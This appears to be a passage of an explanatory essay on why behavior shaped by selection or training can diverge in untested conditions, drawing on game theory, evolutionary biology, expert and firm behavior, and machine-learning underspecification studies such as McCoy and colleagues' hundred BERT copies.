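People can find such errors by experimenting, but they will not find all of them. In *Superstition and Rational Learning* (2003), Fudenberg and Levine compare two beliefs that might discourage crime. If a society teaches its children that lightning strikes criminals, patient young people will try a few crimes, notice that lightning is no more likely to hit them, and stop believing it. The Code of Hammurabi instead had an accused person jump into a river. The accuser took the accused's house if the accused drowned, but was put to death if the accused survived. This works only if accusers believe that the river drowns the guilty more often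 than the innocent.

An accuser would have to accuse innocent people to discover that they fare no differently in the river than the guilty. But accusers get a turn only after a crime, and crimes are rare because the system deters them. An accuser who learned the truth might wait years to use it, so the experiment isn't worth the risk. Fudenberg and Levine conclude that experimenting players will correct false beliefs about what happens one step away from ordinary play, but errors two or more steps away can persist.

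These players reason about what they will gain, but players who learn only by trial and error can leave otherwise untested behavior in place even when other people's mistakes occasionally test it. *Learning To Be Imperfect* (Gale, Binmore and Samuelson, 1995) studies this in the *ultimatum game*, where the proposer can offer any share of a sum. Subgame perfection predicts that responders will accept even a tiny share, but in laboratory experiments the most common offer is half, and people regularly refuse low offers.

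One might expect mistakes to solve the problem. If a few proposers make low offers by accident, responders who refuse them lose money and should slowly disappear. Let *x* be the share of proposers who make the high offer in the two-offer game, and *y* the share of responders who would accept the low one. In the standard model of how successful strategies spread, *y* grows at the rate

*y*(1 − *y*)(1 − *x*)

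The last factor is the frequency of low offers. The payoff gap is $1, so the pressure to accept a low offer is again frequency times payoff. This pressure falls toward zero as nearly everyone comes to make the high offer.

Gale and colleagues assume that some proposers and some responders confuse the game with another and choose at random. Confused responders push the share who would refuse a low offer toward one half. If more than a third would refuse, a low offer earns less than $2 on average, so the high offer is better. Suppose one proposer in 10,000 and one responder in 1,000 is confused. The equations then have a stable state in which about 12 offers in 100,000 are low and 47 percent of responders would refuse a low offer. Such states exist however small the error rates are, as long as responders err at least about 5.8 times as often as proposers. Gale and colleagues expect responders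 to be more careless because they have less at stake when offers are low.

They also simulated the full game with a sum of 40 units and a minimum offer of 1, starting with every strategy equally common.

| Responders' error rate compared with proposers' | Usual offer in the end |
|---|---|
| 10 times as high | 9 |
| Equal | 7 |
| One tenth | 2 or 3 |
| One hundredth | 1 |

When they let error rates depend on how much the players had at stake, the usual offer was 9 for all 16 combinations of settings. They use the same reasoning to explain why people tip in restaurants they will never visit again. The sums are too small and the occasions too rare for learning to eliminate the habit.

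Gale and colleagues expect random shocks to move the population to the subgame-perfect outcome over an extremely long time, though they consider this too long to matter in experiments. The result depends on learners who respond weakly to small differences in payoff. Someone who compared $1 with nothing and always took the larger amount would accept every low offer, however rarely one came.

### What settles untested behavior

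A survivor still has to do something when a novel situation arises. An equation by George Price, on which Frank's honeybee paper also relies, helps to identify what determines it. If *b* is any trait, *w* is success and bars denote averages, then from one generation to the next

*w̄* Δ*b̄* = Cov(*w*, *b*) + E(*w* Δ*b*)

Let *b* be what a variant would do in a situation that never occurs, for example 1 for accepting a low offer and 0 for refusing it. The average of *b* can change because *b* covaries with success or because *b* changes when variants are copied, for example through mutation. Since the situation never occurs, *b* itself has no effect on success, and the two can covary only through other behavior that goes with *b*, or by luck. The average of *b* therefore depends on which variants arise, what else the same rule controls, and chance.

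The ultimatum simulations show how much the supply of variants can matter. In one set of runs, all the responders began with the same minimum acceptable offer, and offers ended at that minimum, whether it was 3 or 9, across a wide range of first offers. The kind of error also matters. In Gale and colleagues' simulations, confused responders picked any minimum from 1 to 40 with equal probability, which kept adding demands far above the ones that selection favors. In *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021) let errors change a responder's minimum by only a few steps. Similar offers then required much higher error rates, and they concluded that Gale and colleagues' result came mainly from the errors' bias toward high demands.

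They also found that these models predict fewer and fewer people at each higher minimum, which does not match laboratory data. The model is therefore probably wrong about why people refuse unfair offers. But the criticism supports the more general point, because the outcome changed with the supply of variants while the payoffs stayed the same. For trained models, the corresponding influence is the *inductive bias* of the training method.

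Selection in tested situations can also change behavior in untested ones, because the same machinery works in both. *Hidden paths to endless forms most wonderful* (La Fortezza, Rendueles and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with *Myxococcus xanthus*, a soil bacterium. When it starves, its cells gather into mounds called fruiting bodies, and some of the cells become spores. The researchers grew populations on nutrient-rich plates for 40 two-week rounds, always transferring the cells that had spread farthest. The bacteria never starved, so selection could not act on fruiting bodies directly.

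When the researchers then starved the populations, those that had evolved on a hard surface still made about as many fruiting bodies as their ancestors. Those from a soft surface had largely lost the ability and produced far fewer spores. Four of the six soft-surface populations had mutations in *lonD*, a gene the bacterium needs to form fruiting bodies, and no hard-surface population did. La Fortezza and colleagues suspect that these mutations helped the cells spread on soft surfaces and damaged the response to starvation as a side effect.

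People may similarly carry rules from one situation to another. Gale and colleagues suggest that laboratory subjects refuse low offers, even when this loses them money, because they bring habits from everyday bargaining. Refusing has benefited them there, since it can build a reputation for toughness or leave time to find a better deal.

Chance explains some of the differences between populations with the same history. Three of the six hard-surface populations lost part of their ability to make spores, and the other three kept all of it. The bacteria sequenced from the first three all had a mutation in a gene called *hsfB*, and those from the other three did not. All six had lived under the same conditions, so no one could have predicted which three would decline, even with complete knowledge of those conditions.

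Predicting untested behavior therefore requires knowing how the behavior comes about. A biologist who knew what *lonD* does and saw the mutation would have had good reason to expect that the soft-surface bacteria could no longer form fruiting bodies, but a list of everything the bacteria had experienced would not have shown this. Similarly, an economist who knew that a firm followed the full-cost rule could predict that it would shut down at $8.

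That firm would shut down every time, so behavior that selection has not determined can be perfectly regular. It also usually has limits. *Adaptation, Plasticity, and Extinction in a Changing Environment* notes that, in theory, an organism's response could take any shape in conditions its ancestors rarely met. But genes probably constrain the shape, and many responses level off at a physiological limit, since an animal's body size or metabolic rate cannot rise forever. A forecaster who gives every possible action the same probability is still making an assumption about mechanism. Gale and colleagues did this for their confused responders, and the assumption produced most of their result.

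## Animals, skilled people and firms in unfamiliar conditions

Behavior in a novel situation may turn out well even if selection did not determine it. An animal's old response may happen to suit the new conditions, and people can think about what to do. Researchers can't use algebra to work out how often this happens. Instead, biologists have studied animals that live among human inventions, and economists have given experts unfamiliar tasks and watched firms enter new markets.

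### Beetles on bottles and insects on solar panels

In September 1981, the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz saw two male jewel beetles trying to mate with a 375-milliliter beer bottle near Dongara in Western Australia, according to Australian Geographic's *Australia’s beer-loving jewel beetle*. Males of this kind fly a meter or two above the ground, looking for the large, flightless females.

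KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013) describes a small test that Gwynne and Rentz ran after finding more bottles with beetles on them. They placed four bottles on open ground where passing males could see them. Within 30 minutes, two had attracted beetles. Six males in all mounted bottles, and each stayed until the researchers removed him. One male held on while ants bit his genitals.

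Female beetles are big, shiny and golden brown, with small dimples on their wing cases. The bottles were also shiny and brown, with rows of small bumps near the base. Beer did not attract the males, since the bottles had long been dry and the males did not gather at the open end. A male that pursues large, shiny, brown, dimpled things will find females as long as nothing else in the scrub fits that description. Newer bottles are darker and lack the bumps, so they are probably less attractive to males, but rangers have since reported males landing on fluorescent safety clothing.

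Biologists speak of an *evolutionary mismatch* when a trait causes harm in one environment that it did not cause in the environment where it evolved. An *evolutionary trap* is a narrower case. After a sudden change, an animal still relies on a cue that used to lead to good choices, so it chooses badly even though better options are available.

Such stories are easy to make up, and critics have dismissed many of them as "just-so stories". ProSocial World's *Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It* (2024) sets out what someone who claims a mismatch has to show. They must name a trait, the environment in which it evolved and the new environment, then give evidence of the trait's effects in both, showing that they are worse in the new one. "Worse" usually means fewer surviving offspring, though the article also counts harm to welfare, such as a disease that strikes after people have had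 their children.

The beetle example meets only part of this standard. Gwynne and Rentz identified the trait and both environments, but their two-page note, *Beetles on the Bottle* (1983), does not measure how many offspring the males lost by courting bottles. The sample of six beetles is also small.

Insects that lay their eggs in water are a much better documented case. They find water partly by the light it reflects, which is *polarized*, meaning that its waves vibrate mostly in one direction. Few other natural surfaces polarize light this way, but solar panels do. ProSocial World reports that in 2010 Gábor Horváth and colleagues measured the light from panels and from water, then let several species choose between surfaces. The panels polarized light even more strongly than water did. The insects preferred the panels and laid their eggs on them, where the eggs could not survive.

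Horváth's team then added white borders, which do not polarize light, to the panels, and this made them 10 to 26 times less attractive to the insects. Apparently the insects look for a large unbroken reflecting surface, and white lines break it up. This result supports the team's account of the mechanism more strongly than any number of insects found on panels, because the researchers used that account to predict behavior on a surface that no insect had met before.

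Many claims about humans are harder to check. ProSocial World discusses atherosclerosis, the buildup of deposits in the arteries. The disease may never have occurred under ancestral conditions, in which case it cannot be a trait that evolved there. To explain it, a researcher would have to find out which older traits and which parts of modern life combine to cause it, perhaps a taste for fat together with cheap food, and rule out other explanations such as infection or ordinary aging.

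A trait that is clearly harmful in a new environment need not have been useful in the old one. Birds on remote islands often lose their fear of mammals, and when rats and cats arrive, they kill the birds. Like a bacterium's unused ability to form spores, the fear may disappear because it is a disadvantage or through random mutation alone.

Biologists call an old trait a mismatch only if it is harmful in a new environment, so a collection of mismatches does not show how often old behavior fails in new places. City pigeons, for example, descend from birds that nest on cliffs, and window ledges suit them well. ProSocial World notes that many species are declining because they cope badly with human surroundings, while others do so well that we call them pests.

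### Executing adaptations

Generalizing from cases like these, the psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby argued in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992) that animals, including people, execute adaptations rather than maximize fitness, which is success in leaving descendants. A fitness maximizer would do whatever leads to the most descendants in any environment. An adaptation executor acts on particular mechanisms, such as hunger or sexual desire, that led to descendants in the environment where they evolved, and it continues to act on them elsewhere.

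In the old environment, it is hard to tell the two apart. Someone who wants sex and cares for the resulting children will leave about as many descendants as someone who wants descendants. Reliable contraception separates the two possibilities. A man trying to maximize his descendants would never use it, and he would compete fiercely for the chance to donate to sperm banks. Most men do neither of these things. (Some writers on AI treat this as an analogy for training.)

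Tooby and Cosmides's distinction is about what the mechanisms respond to, and it is compatible with a great deal of intelligence. A couple who use contraception while they save for a house are planning years ahead. Their behavior looks like a failure only to someone who expected them to maximize their number of descendants.

Biologists often predict how animals will behave without studying the mechanisms behind the behavior. They calculate which behavior would leave the most offspring in a given situation and expect animals to show it. This usually involves the "phenotypic gambit", the assumption that genetics will not prevent the best trait from evolving. In *Exposing the behavioral gambit*, Fawcett, Hamblin and Giraldeau (2013) identified a second assumption, which they called the *behavioral gambit*. Animals adjust much of their behavior by learning, and biologists who use this method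 implicitly assume that the way animals learn does not prevent them from arriving at the best behavior.

A simple learning rule shows how the assumption can fail. Suppose a bird keeps an estimate of how many seeds it will find on a visit to a bush. After each visit it moves the estimate part of the way toward what it actually found:

new estimate = old estimate + *α* × (seeds found − old estimate)

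The number *α*, between 0 and 1, is the learning rate. Suppose the bush has been yielding 10 seeds a visit and suddenly drops to 2, while another bush nearby yields 5. A bird with a learning rate of 0.5 lowers its estimate from 10 to 6 and then to 4, so it moves after two visits. A bird with a rate of 0.1 moves after ten.

The slow learner has an advantage where bushes rarely change but a visit to a good bush sometimes finds nothing by chance. After two such visits, the fast learner's estimate falls to 2.5 and it abandons the bush. The slow learner's estimate is still 8.1, so it stays. Selection in such a place would favor slow learning. If people then planted a garden where the best bush changed every few days, the slow learner could still learn about the new bushes, but only at the speed that suited its ancestors' environment, so it would spend most of its time at the wrong bush.

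Starlings have made odd choices of this sort in experiments. In *Energetic State During Learning Affects Foraging Choices in Starlings* (2004), Marsh, Schuck-Paim and Kacelnik taught the birds about one source of food when they were hungry and about another when they had recently eaten. When the two sources were equally good, the starlings later preferred the one they had learned about while hungry. A bird that values food by how much it helped at the time will usually choose sensibly in the wild, where it tends to meet each source in various states of hunger. In the experiment, the birds learned about each source in only one state.

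In *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments*, Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues apply similar reasoning to many apparent biases in animals and people. Natural environments vary from place to place, and conditions at one moment tend to resemble those a moment earlier. A rule that exploits such patterns can look irrational in a laboratory task that removes them. This explanation is plausible, but it needs the same kind of support as any other mismatch claim, because a biologist can almost always imagine some environment in which an odd choice would have been a good one.

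### People in new habitats

Humans are the best evidence against generalizing too far from the beetles. Over tens of thousands of years, people spread from Africa into deserts, rainforests, the Arctic coast and remote Pacific islands. Genetic change helped in some places, such as high mountains, but much of this expansion was too fast to depend on it. People made clothes, boats and traps, and their children learned to make them.

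Researchers disagree about how people managed this. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *The Cognitive Niche* (2010), emphasizes reasoning about cause and effect, along with language and cooperation. A hunter who understands why a snare works can design one for an animal nobody has hunted before. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The Cultural Niche*, reply that no individual is clever enough to work out how to live in the Arctic. In their view, people succeed there by copying techniques that improved in small steps over many generations, often without knowing why the techniques work.

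In 1846, ice trapped two British ships under John Franklin near King William Island in northern Canada. Inuit families lived in the region by hunting seals through holes in the ice and wearing layered caribou skins. Franklin's men were intelligent and had years of supplies, but all 129 died. Roald Amundsen's small Norwegian crew spent two winters on the island from 1903, learned about clothing and dog sleds from the local Inuit, and survived. The comparison supports Boyd and colleagues, but Franklin's party was also far larger and weakened by illness, and the land might not have fed a hundred extra people however well they hunted.

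If Boyd and colleagues are right, people thrive in new habitats largely because they go through new rounds of trial and copying there. We can then be fairly confident that a human population will eventually find a way to live in a new place, but much less confident that the first arrivals will. To the extent that Pinker is right, the first arrivals should do better than this suggests, because they can reject some fatal ideas without trying them.

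### Footballers in the laboratory

Friedman's example of the expert billiard player assumes a familiar table. Economists have since tested whether experts still behave like maximizers when a task looks different but has the same logic. The best-known experiments involve penalty kicks in professional football (soccer).

In a penalty kick, a kicker shoots from 12 yards with only the goalkeeper defending the goal. The ball arrives too fast for the goalkeeper to wait and see where it goes, so both players must pick a side at nearly the same moment, and each wants to be unpredictable. Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals play minimax*, examined 1,417 penalties from real matches. Kickers shoot better toward one side, usually the left for a right-footed player. The kicker's chance of scoring was roughly as follows.

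| | Goalkeeper dives to kicker's weaker side | Goalkeeper dives to kicker's stronger side |
|---|---|---|
| Kick to weaker side | 58% | 95% |
| Kick to stronger side | 93% | 70% |

If the goalkeeper dives to the weaker side 42 percent of the time, the kicker scores about 80 percent of the time on either side and cannot gain by favoring one. By a similar calculation, the kicker should shoot to the weaker side 39 percent of the time. Game theorists call this *minimax* play because each player minimizes the opponent's best possible result. In the matches, goalkeepers dived to the weaker side 42 percent of the time and kickers shot there 40 percent of the time.

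Minimax play also requires *serial independence*, meaning that nobody could predict a player's next choice from earlier ones. Most people find this difficult. When asked to imitate coin tosses, they switch between heads and tails too often. Palacios-Huerta found that the footballers' choices also passed the test for serial independence.

In *Experientia Docet*, Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2008) then had twenty pairs of Spanish professionals, each a kicker and a goalkeeper, repeatedly play a laboratory game in which both secretly picked one of two options. The chances of winning were 60, 95, 90 and 70 percent, similar to the four figures above for real penalties. The professionals played very close to the equilibrium, and their choices were serially independent. College students who played the same game were far from the equilibrium.

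The researchers also used a card game by Barry O'Neill that none of the subjects had seen before. Each player secretly chooses an ace, a two, a three or a joker. The first player wins if both choose jokers or if they choose two different number cards (the ace counts as one), and the second player wins otherwise. In equilibrium, both players choose the joker 40 percent of the time and each other card 20 percent of the time, and the first player wins 40 percent of the rounds. Palacios-Huerta and Volij again found that the professionals played close to equilibrium. This was remarkable because choosing among four cards is nothing like taking a penalty kick, and it suggested that the players had acquired a general ability to be unpredictable that they could use in a novel situation.

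In *What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field*, Levitt, List and Reiley (2010) tested whether college students, professional bridge players, world-class poker players and professional footballers from the American league would use minimax strategies in laboratory games. Poker players seemed especially promising because they make a living by being hard to read at cards. In general, none of the four groups came close to minimax play. The researchers also had professionals play against preprogrammed computers and fill in questionnaires afterwards. They concluded that the players most likely could not transfer their skill from its familiar setting to the laboratory.

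John Wooders's *Does Experience Teach?* (2010) reanalyzes the Spanish data and casts doubt on the original result. It compares each player's choices in the first half of the experiment with those in the second. Professionals who had chosen an option too often in the first half tended to choose it too rarely in the second, so their overall frequencies were close to the equilibrium partly because they were correcting themselves. The American footballers may also have been less skilled at penalties than the Spanish ones, which could explain why the two studies got different results.

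When people choose at random, their totals vary. Suppose many people play O'Neill's game for 200 rounds, each choosing the joker with 40 percent probability every round. They will average 80 jokers, but about a third will miss 80 by seven or more. If nearly everyone finishes within two or three of 80, they must be keeping a rough count, and an opponent who notices could exploit it. Wooders found that the distribution of choices across the professionals was far from what minimax play implies. On each of his tests, the students' behavior fit the theory better than the professionals' did.

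A habit of balancing choices over a hundred rounds would do a footballer little harm in matches, because a regular penalty taker might get ten kicks in a season, weeks apart and against different goalkeepers. Matches test whether a player can avoid an obvious pattern over a handful of kicks, but hardly test whether he can make 200 unpredictable choices in one afternoon.

*A Sharp Test of the Portability of Expertise* (Green, Rao and Rothschild, 2016) reports another series of studies that supports Levitt and colleagues. Green and colleagues gave experts a task with the same logical structure as one they were skilled at, but without the familiar context, and their performance fell sharply. Green and colleagues think this supports as-if reasoning in familiar settings, because it suggests that experience gives people rules of thumb that work well there. They see little sign that the experts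 understood the general principle behind the task.

Low motivation may partly explain why experts do worse in laboratories, but it is probably not the whole explanation. *Expertise in the Field Fades in the Lab* tested one group of experts in both settings and found that their predictions were much less consistent with one another in the laboratory. It lists low motivation as a possible cause. If that were the only cause, we might expect the experts to stay bad at the task, but an earlier version of the study by Green and colleagues reports that they improved with repetition, and faster than novices of comparable ability. So the experts did bring something useful with them, but needed practice in the new setting to use it.

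### Firms in a new electricity market

Firms have more money at stake than experimental subjects, and they can hire people to analyze a new problem. A change in British electricity regulation let economists observe how firms use these advantages.

The alternating current in Britain's grid has to stay close to 50 cycles per second. When demand suddenly rises, the frequency drops, and some power stations must increase their output within seconds. The grid operator pays stations to be ready for this, a service called *frequency response*. In November 2005, a reform let station owners set their own prices for the service every month. They knew their own costs fairly well, but nobody knew how much the operator would buy at each price or what competitors would charge.

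Doraszelski, Lewis and Pakes (2018), in *Just Starting Out*, followed this market for six years. Prices rose for more than a year and then fell for about two. An earlier account by Pakes (2015), also titled *Just starting out*, describes the beginning as volatile, with some firms exploring different prices while others hardly changed theirs. As prices fell, the firms' bids became much more similar. From about three and a half years after the market opened, price changes were small and rare, and prices were consistent with a Nash equilibrium.

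Doraszelski and colleagues compared an equilibrium model with two kinds of learning model. In *fictitious play*, a firm assumes that its competitors will behave as they have in the past. If a rival has bid £4 in nine months and £6 in three, the firm expects £4 with 75 percent probability and chooses its best bid accordingly. In *adaptive learning*, a firm also updates its estimate of demand based on what it sells at different prices. Before bidding settled down, the learning models predicted bids better than the equilibrium model did.

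The study gives some support to both sides of the dispute between Friedman and Winter. Firms did reach an equilibrium, and the study explains this by learning, which doesn't require bad bidders to go out of business. Unlike Winter's full-cost firms, the firms in the learning models try to maximize profit, and they make mistakes because their forecasts are wrong. But an economist who had assumed equilibrium from the first day would have been using the inferior model for more than half of the six years. Conditions were also favorable, since firms could revise their bids every month in what Pakes calls an otherwise stable environment. A market whose rules or technology changed every two years might never reach equilibrium.

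The path firms take can also affect which equilibrium they reach. In the ten-firm industry that illustrated Winter's objection, costs and demand fixed the price to which the market would return. When a few large firms watch one another, there may be several equilibria. *Firm Learning and Market Equilibrium*, an article from the National Bureau of Economic Research, explains that one firm's choice can determine which response is best for another, and that a different first choice would lead them to a different equilibrium. To predict even the final equilibrium, a forecaster might then need to know how the firms learn.

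Experience did not teach every power company in Texas to bid well. Hortaçsu and Puller (2008), in *Understanding Strategic Bidding in Multi-Unit Auctions*, studied a market in which companies offered electricity every hour at a schedule of prices. They used detailed cost data to calculate the most profitable schedule for each firm. Large sellers came close to it, but small sellers asked far too much for additional power. A company that could generate another megawatt-hour for $20 might, for example, offer it only at $100 and sell nothing when the market price was $40.

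Large and small firms bid under the same rules, so the difference probably comes from how much they had to gain. A team of analysts costs about the same whether it improves the sale of 1,000 megawatt-hours or 10, so a small seller may reasonably decide not to hire one. Firms also sold most of their power through contracts outside this market, so poor bidding here was unlikely to ruin them. Friedman's argument works best where a mistake costs enough that someone notices it or the firm fails.

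### Aumann's rule rationality

Standard economics assumes that people choose the best action in each situation, but behavioral economists have documented many cases in which they do not. Robert Aumann, a game theorist who shared the 2005 Nobel prize in economics, proposed in *Rule-Rationality versus Act-Rationality* (2008) that people follow rules that usually serve them well, and that these rules come from evolution and learning. In *A Synthesis of Behavioural and Mainstream Economics* (2019), he argued that evolution works on common situations, so the rules it produces may do badly in exceptional or contrived ones.

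Suppose a shopper always buys the larger jar because it usually costs less per gram. On 95 out of 100 trips, the rule saves 50 cents each time. On the other five, the store charges more per gram for the larger jar, and the rule loses 40 cents each time. Over 100 trips the shopper saves $45.50 without checking the price per gram. A psychologist who filled a shelf with only the five unusual products would see the shopper choose wrongly every time and might report a bias.

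In the standard theory, which Aumann calls *act-rationality*, a person chooses the action with the highest payoff in the current situation. Under *rule-rationality*, the person follows the rule with the highest average payoff across all the situations it applies to. If rules could be as detailed as needed, the best rule would prescribe the best action in every situation that occurs, and the two theories would differ only about situations that never occur. Real rules are coarse, so the theories also differ about situations that do occur. The shopper's rule treats all jars alike, so the shopper makes mistakes even with products that are sold every day.

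Aumann's theory fits much of the evidence from skilled people. If Levitt and colleagues are right, professionals did well in matches but poorly with abstract versions of the same problem. The theory also gives a reason to expect people to do well in ordinary life, which a list of biases does not.

The theory could explain any behavior if researchers were free to credit good choices to a good rule and blame bad ones on a contrived situation. To avoid this, they have to say which situations are usual before seeing how people behave in them. The theory then makes testable predictions. For example, people should not keep making serious mistakes in situations they meet constantly and whose results they can see.

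Professional sport may provide a counterexample, because people with years of practice make errors there in common decisions with large rewards. Kovash and Levitt (2009), in *Professionals Do Not Play Minimax*, analyzed more than three million baseball pitches and 125,000 plays in American football. Pitchers threw too many fastballs, and football teams passed too rarely. In both sports, teams also switched between options too predictably. Kovash and Levitt estimated that correcting these errors could win a baseball team up to two more games a season.

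Aumann could reply that two wins in a 162-game season is a small loss, and too hard to trace to the choice of pitches for a team to learn from it. That seems reasonable for baseball, but it weakens the theory if "usual" comes to mean "usual, with large and obvious consequences". It would also make Aumann's view harder to distinguish from the simpler idea that people learn from clear feedback.

A direct test would have to separate unfamiliarity from difficulty, because rare problems are often hard too. Researchers could record how often people face different decisions, then give them problems with the same logical structure and stakes, some from familiar settings and some from unfamiliar ones. If people made as many mistakes in the familiar versions as in the unfamiliar ones, Aumann's theory would be wrong. The study by Green and colleagues is close to this design, and its result supports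 his theory. The improvement with practice also fits the theory, since an unfamiliar task becomes familiar when people repeat it enough.

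## Machine-learning models that match in testing and differ in use

Machine-learning researchers can control what their models learn from, whereas economists who study footballers or power companies can't control their subjects' experience. The researchers can train the same model a hundred times on the same examples, confirm that all the copies do equally well, and then test them on kinds of examples that were rare in training.

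### What a test score covers

Suppose an engineer has 60,000 emails that office workers have labeled as spam or legitimate. She sets aside 10,000 at random and trains a filter on the rest, adjusting it until it makes few mistakes on them. A large model can achieve this by memorizing its training examples, so she then tests the filter on the 10,000 emails she set aside. Researchers call this *held-out testing*.

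If the test emails and the filter's future emails are independent draws from the same distribution, a standard result limits the difference between the measured error rate and the true one. With *n* test emails, there is at least a 95 percent chance that the difference is no more than √(ln 40 / (2*n*)), which is 1.4 percentage points for 10,000 emails. A filter that gets 2 percent of those emails wrong will very probably get no more than 3.4 percent of future emails wrong. The engineer can predict this without knowing how the filter works, just as Friedman didn't need to know how managers made decisions.

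Most research in machine learning makes this *same-distribution assumption*, as Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) note in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only an average, and rare situations have little effect on that average, just as they have little effect on a variant's average success. If the filter always misjudges a type of email that makes up one in 5,000 messages, its error rate rises by only 0.02 percentage points.

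Suppose the engineer installs the filter for a hospital pharmacist, who gets many legitimate messages about drug prices. The guarantee no longer applies, and testing the filter on a million more office emails would not restore it.

### A bound on error after a shift

Ben-David and colleagues asked when a model trained in one setting (the source) will also do well in another (the target). For any model in a given class, such as all the filters of a certain design, they proved that

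*ε*(target) ≤ *ε*(source) + *D* + *λ*

Here *ε* is the model's error rate. *D* is the largest difference, for any pair of models in the class, between how often the two disagree on source examples and how often they disagree on target examples. It is half of what the paper calls the HΔH-divergence. *λ* is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single model in the class can achieve. If the office filter has an error rate of 2 percent, *D* is 6 percent and *λ* is 3 percent, it will misclassify at most 11 percent of the pharmacist's email.

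The engineer can estimate only the first term from her office data. She needs some of the pharmacist's emails to estimate *D*, but they can be unlabeled. She needs labels for them to estimate *λ*, because the pharmacist and the office workers may disagree about what counts as spam. If they disagree a lot, no filter can serve both well. Ben-David and colleagues expect *λ* to be small when people would want to reuse a model, but that is an assumption about the target.

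*D* is large if the class contains two models that agree in the source and disagree in the target, as Winter's two capacity rules do at prices of $10 and $8. Because large neural networks are so flexible, their class will usually contain many such pairs, and the bound may then exceed 100 percent. The model's actual error could still be low, but the engineer can't infer that from the bound.

### Underspecification

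These pairs are a problem because training often fails to produce the better model of the two, as D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many different models that do about equally well on held-out data.

Underspecification differs from cases where the training data reward the wrong behavior. One network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The marks did predict cancer in the data, so a model had to use them to get the best test score, and we would therefore expect retrained copies to share the fault. In an underspecified problem, a model that behaves well in the new setting would score just as high in testing as one that does not, so the training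 procedure cannot distinguish them.

D'Amour and colleagues begin with a textbook model of an epidemic. On average, each infected person infects *β* people per day and stays infectious for *k* days. While nearly everyone is susceptible, infections grow at the rate *β* − 1/*k*, so early data determine this difference but not *β* and *k* separately.

| *β* | *k* | Early growth rate per day | Share of population infected at the peak |
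|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 days | 0.2 | 30% |
| 0.7 | 2 days | 0.2 | 4.5% |

Both versions fit the early weeks equally well, but a hospital planning for the peak would need almost seven times as many beds under the first version. In the researchers' simulation, the starting value of *k* determined which version the fitting procedure returned. A study of how long patients stay infectious would settle which version is right, but more case counts from the same weeks would not.

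Modern image classifiers show the same problem. D'Amour and colleagues trained a standard network 50 times on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, changing only the *random seed*, the number that determines the random choices made during training. The copies averaged 75.9 percent accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, they averaged 19.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on ordinary images did not reliably predict its score on pixelated ones. The spread varied with the kind of change and was only 0.3 points on brightened images.

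Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease differed more on images from a type of camera not used in training than on the ordinary test. Two of the copies gave similarly reliable probabilities of disease for the four camera types used in training, but one was more reliable than the other for the new type. A clinic with the new type could not have used the ordinary test results to choose between them.

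### One hundred runs of one language model

A slightly earlier experiment shows more clearly what such copies may have learned. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained models to decide whether one sentence implies another. They started from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and added a small classifier. They trained 100 copies of the combined model on the same sentence pairs, varying only the classifier's random starting values and the order of the examples.

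On ordinary held-out pairs, all 100 copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent. McCoy and colleagues then tried pairs designed to expose the crude strategy of assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. This strategy fails when the second sentence swaps the subject and object. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor." On such pairs, the worst copy got every answer wrong and the best got 66.2 percent right. The average was 19 percent, far below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

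*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes two groups among these copies: the more successful ones used grammatical structure, while the others treated a sentence almost as an unordered bag of words. It also cites Juneja and colleagues, who found that the two groups sit in separate "basins" of the error function, which are regions of parameter settings with low error. A straight line from one basin to the other passes through settings with higher error, so a copy in the bag-of-words basin is unlikely to leave it during further training on the same data.

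Choosing the copy with the best ordinary score is unlikely to help much. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports on 1,000 training runs of the same size of BERT on a different task, recognizing paraphrases. The runs' test scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but their true accuracy had a standard deviation of only about 0.21 points. The rest of the variation came from the particular questions in the test. The true accuracy of a larger version of BERT varied about ten times as much, so an ordinary test can identify its bad runs.

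Retraining also cannot reveal a mistake that all the copies share. McCoy and colleagues included pairs like "The senators were helped by the managers" and "The senators helped the managers". No copy got more than 4 percent of these right. Someone who checked only for disagreement between the copies would have wrongly concluded that they handled these sentences well.

### How the copies resemble firms

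At a price of $10, Winter's maximizing and full-cost firms earned the same profit. The BERT copies likewise scored nearly the same on ordinary sentence pairs, although some used grammar and others mostly counted shared words. Swapped sentences, like a price of $8, made the rules lead to different results. In both cases, an observer who had only the records from ordinary conditions could not have told which rule a particular survivor was following.

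The firms' records matched exactly because they took the same action at $10. Any two BERT copies had nearly equal totals but gave different answers to about 7 percent of the ordinary pairs. Someone who studied the individual answers might therefore have learned something about how the copies differed, which no one could learn about the firms from their identical records.

Unlike the firms, the copies never competed with each other. Each was selected separately, and together they show the range of results that the same process can produce from slightly different starting points. Winter's model instead starts with a mixture of rules and shows which ones competition would remove.

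The managers of a full-cost firm may also change their rule after a bad year, but a copy of BERT that gets a swapped sentence wrong does not change unless someone retrains it.

Vromen objected that Nelson and Winter had merely assumed that full-cost firms were present. McCoy and colleagues needed no such assumption, because ordinary training produced both groups of copies and they could rerun it as often as they liked.

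### What chooses among equally good models

If the training examples don't determine which model comes out, the result depends on the learning method and on chance. The method's tendency to favor some solutions over others is its *inductive bias*. A method that favors smooth curves and one that favors straight lines may both fit the same ten points but predict different values for the eleventh. McCoy and colleagues think BERT's bias was too weak for this task to favor one solution among many, so the starting values and the order of the examples determined which one it learned. They suggest using models with stronger biases or training data that cover more kinds of sentence.

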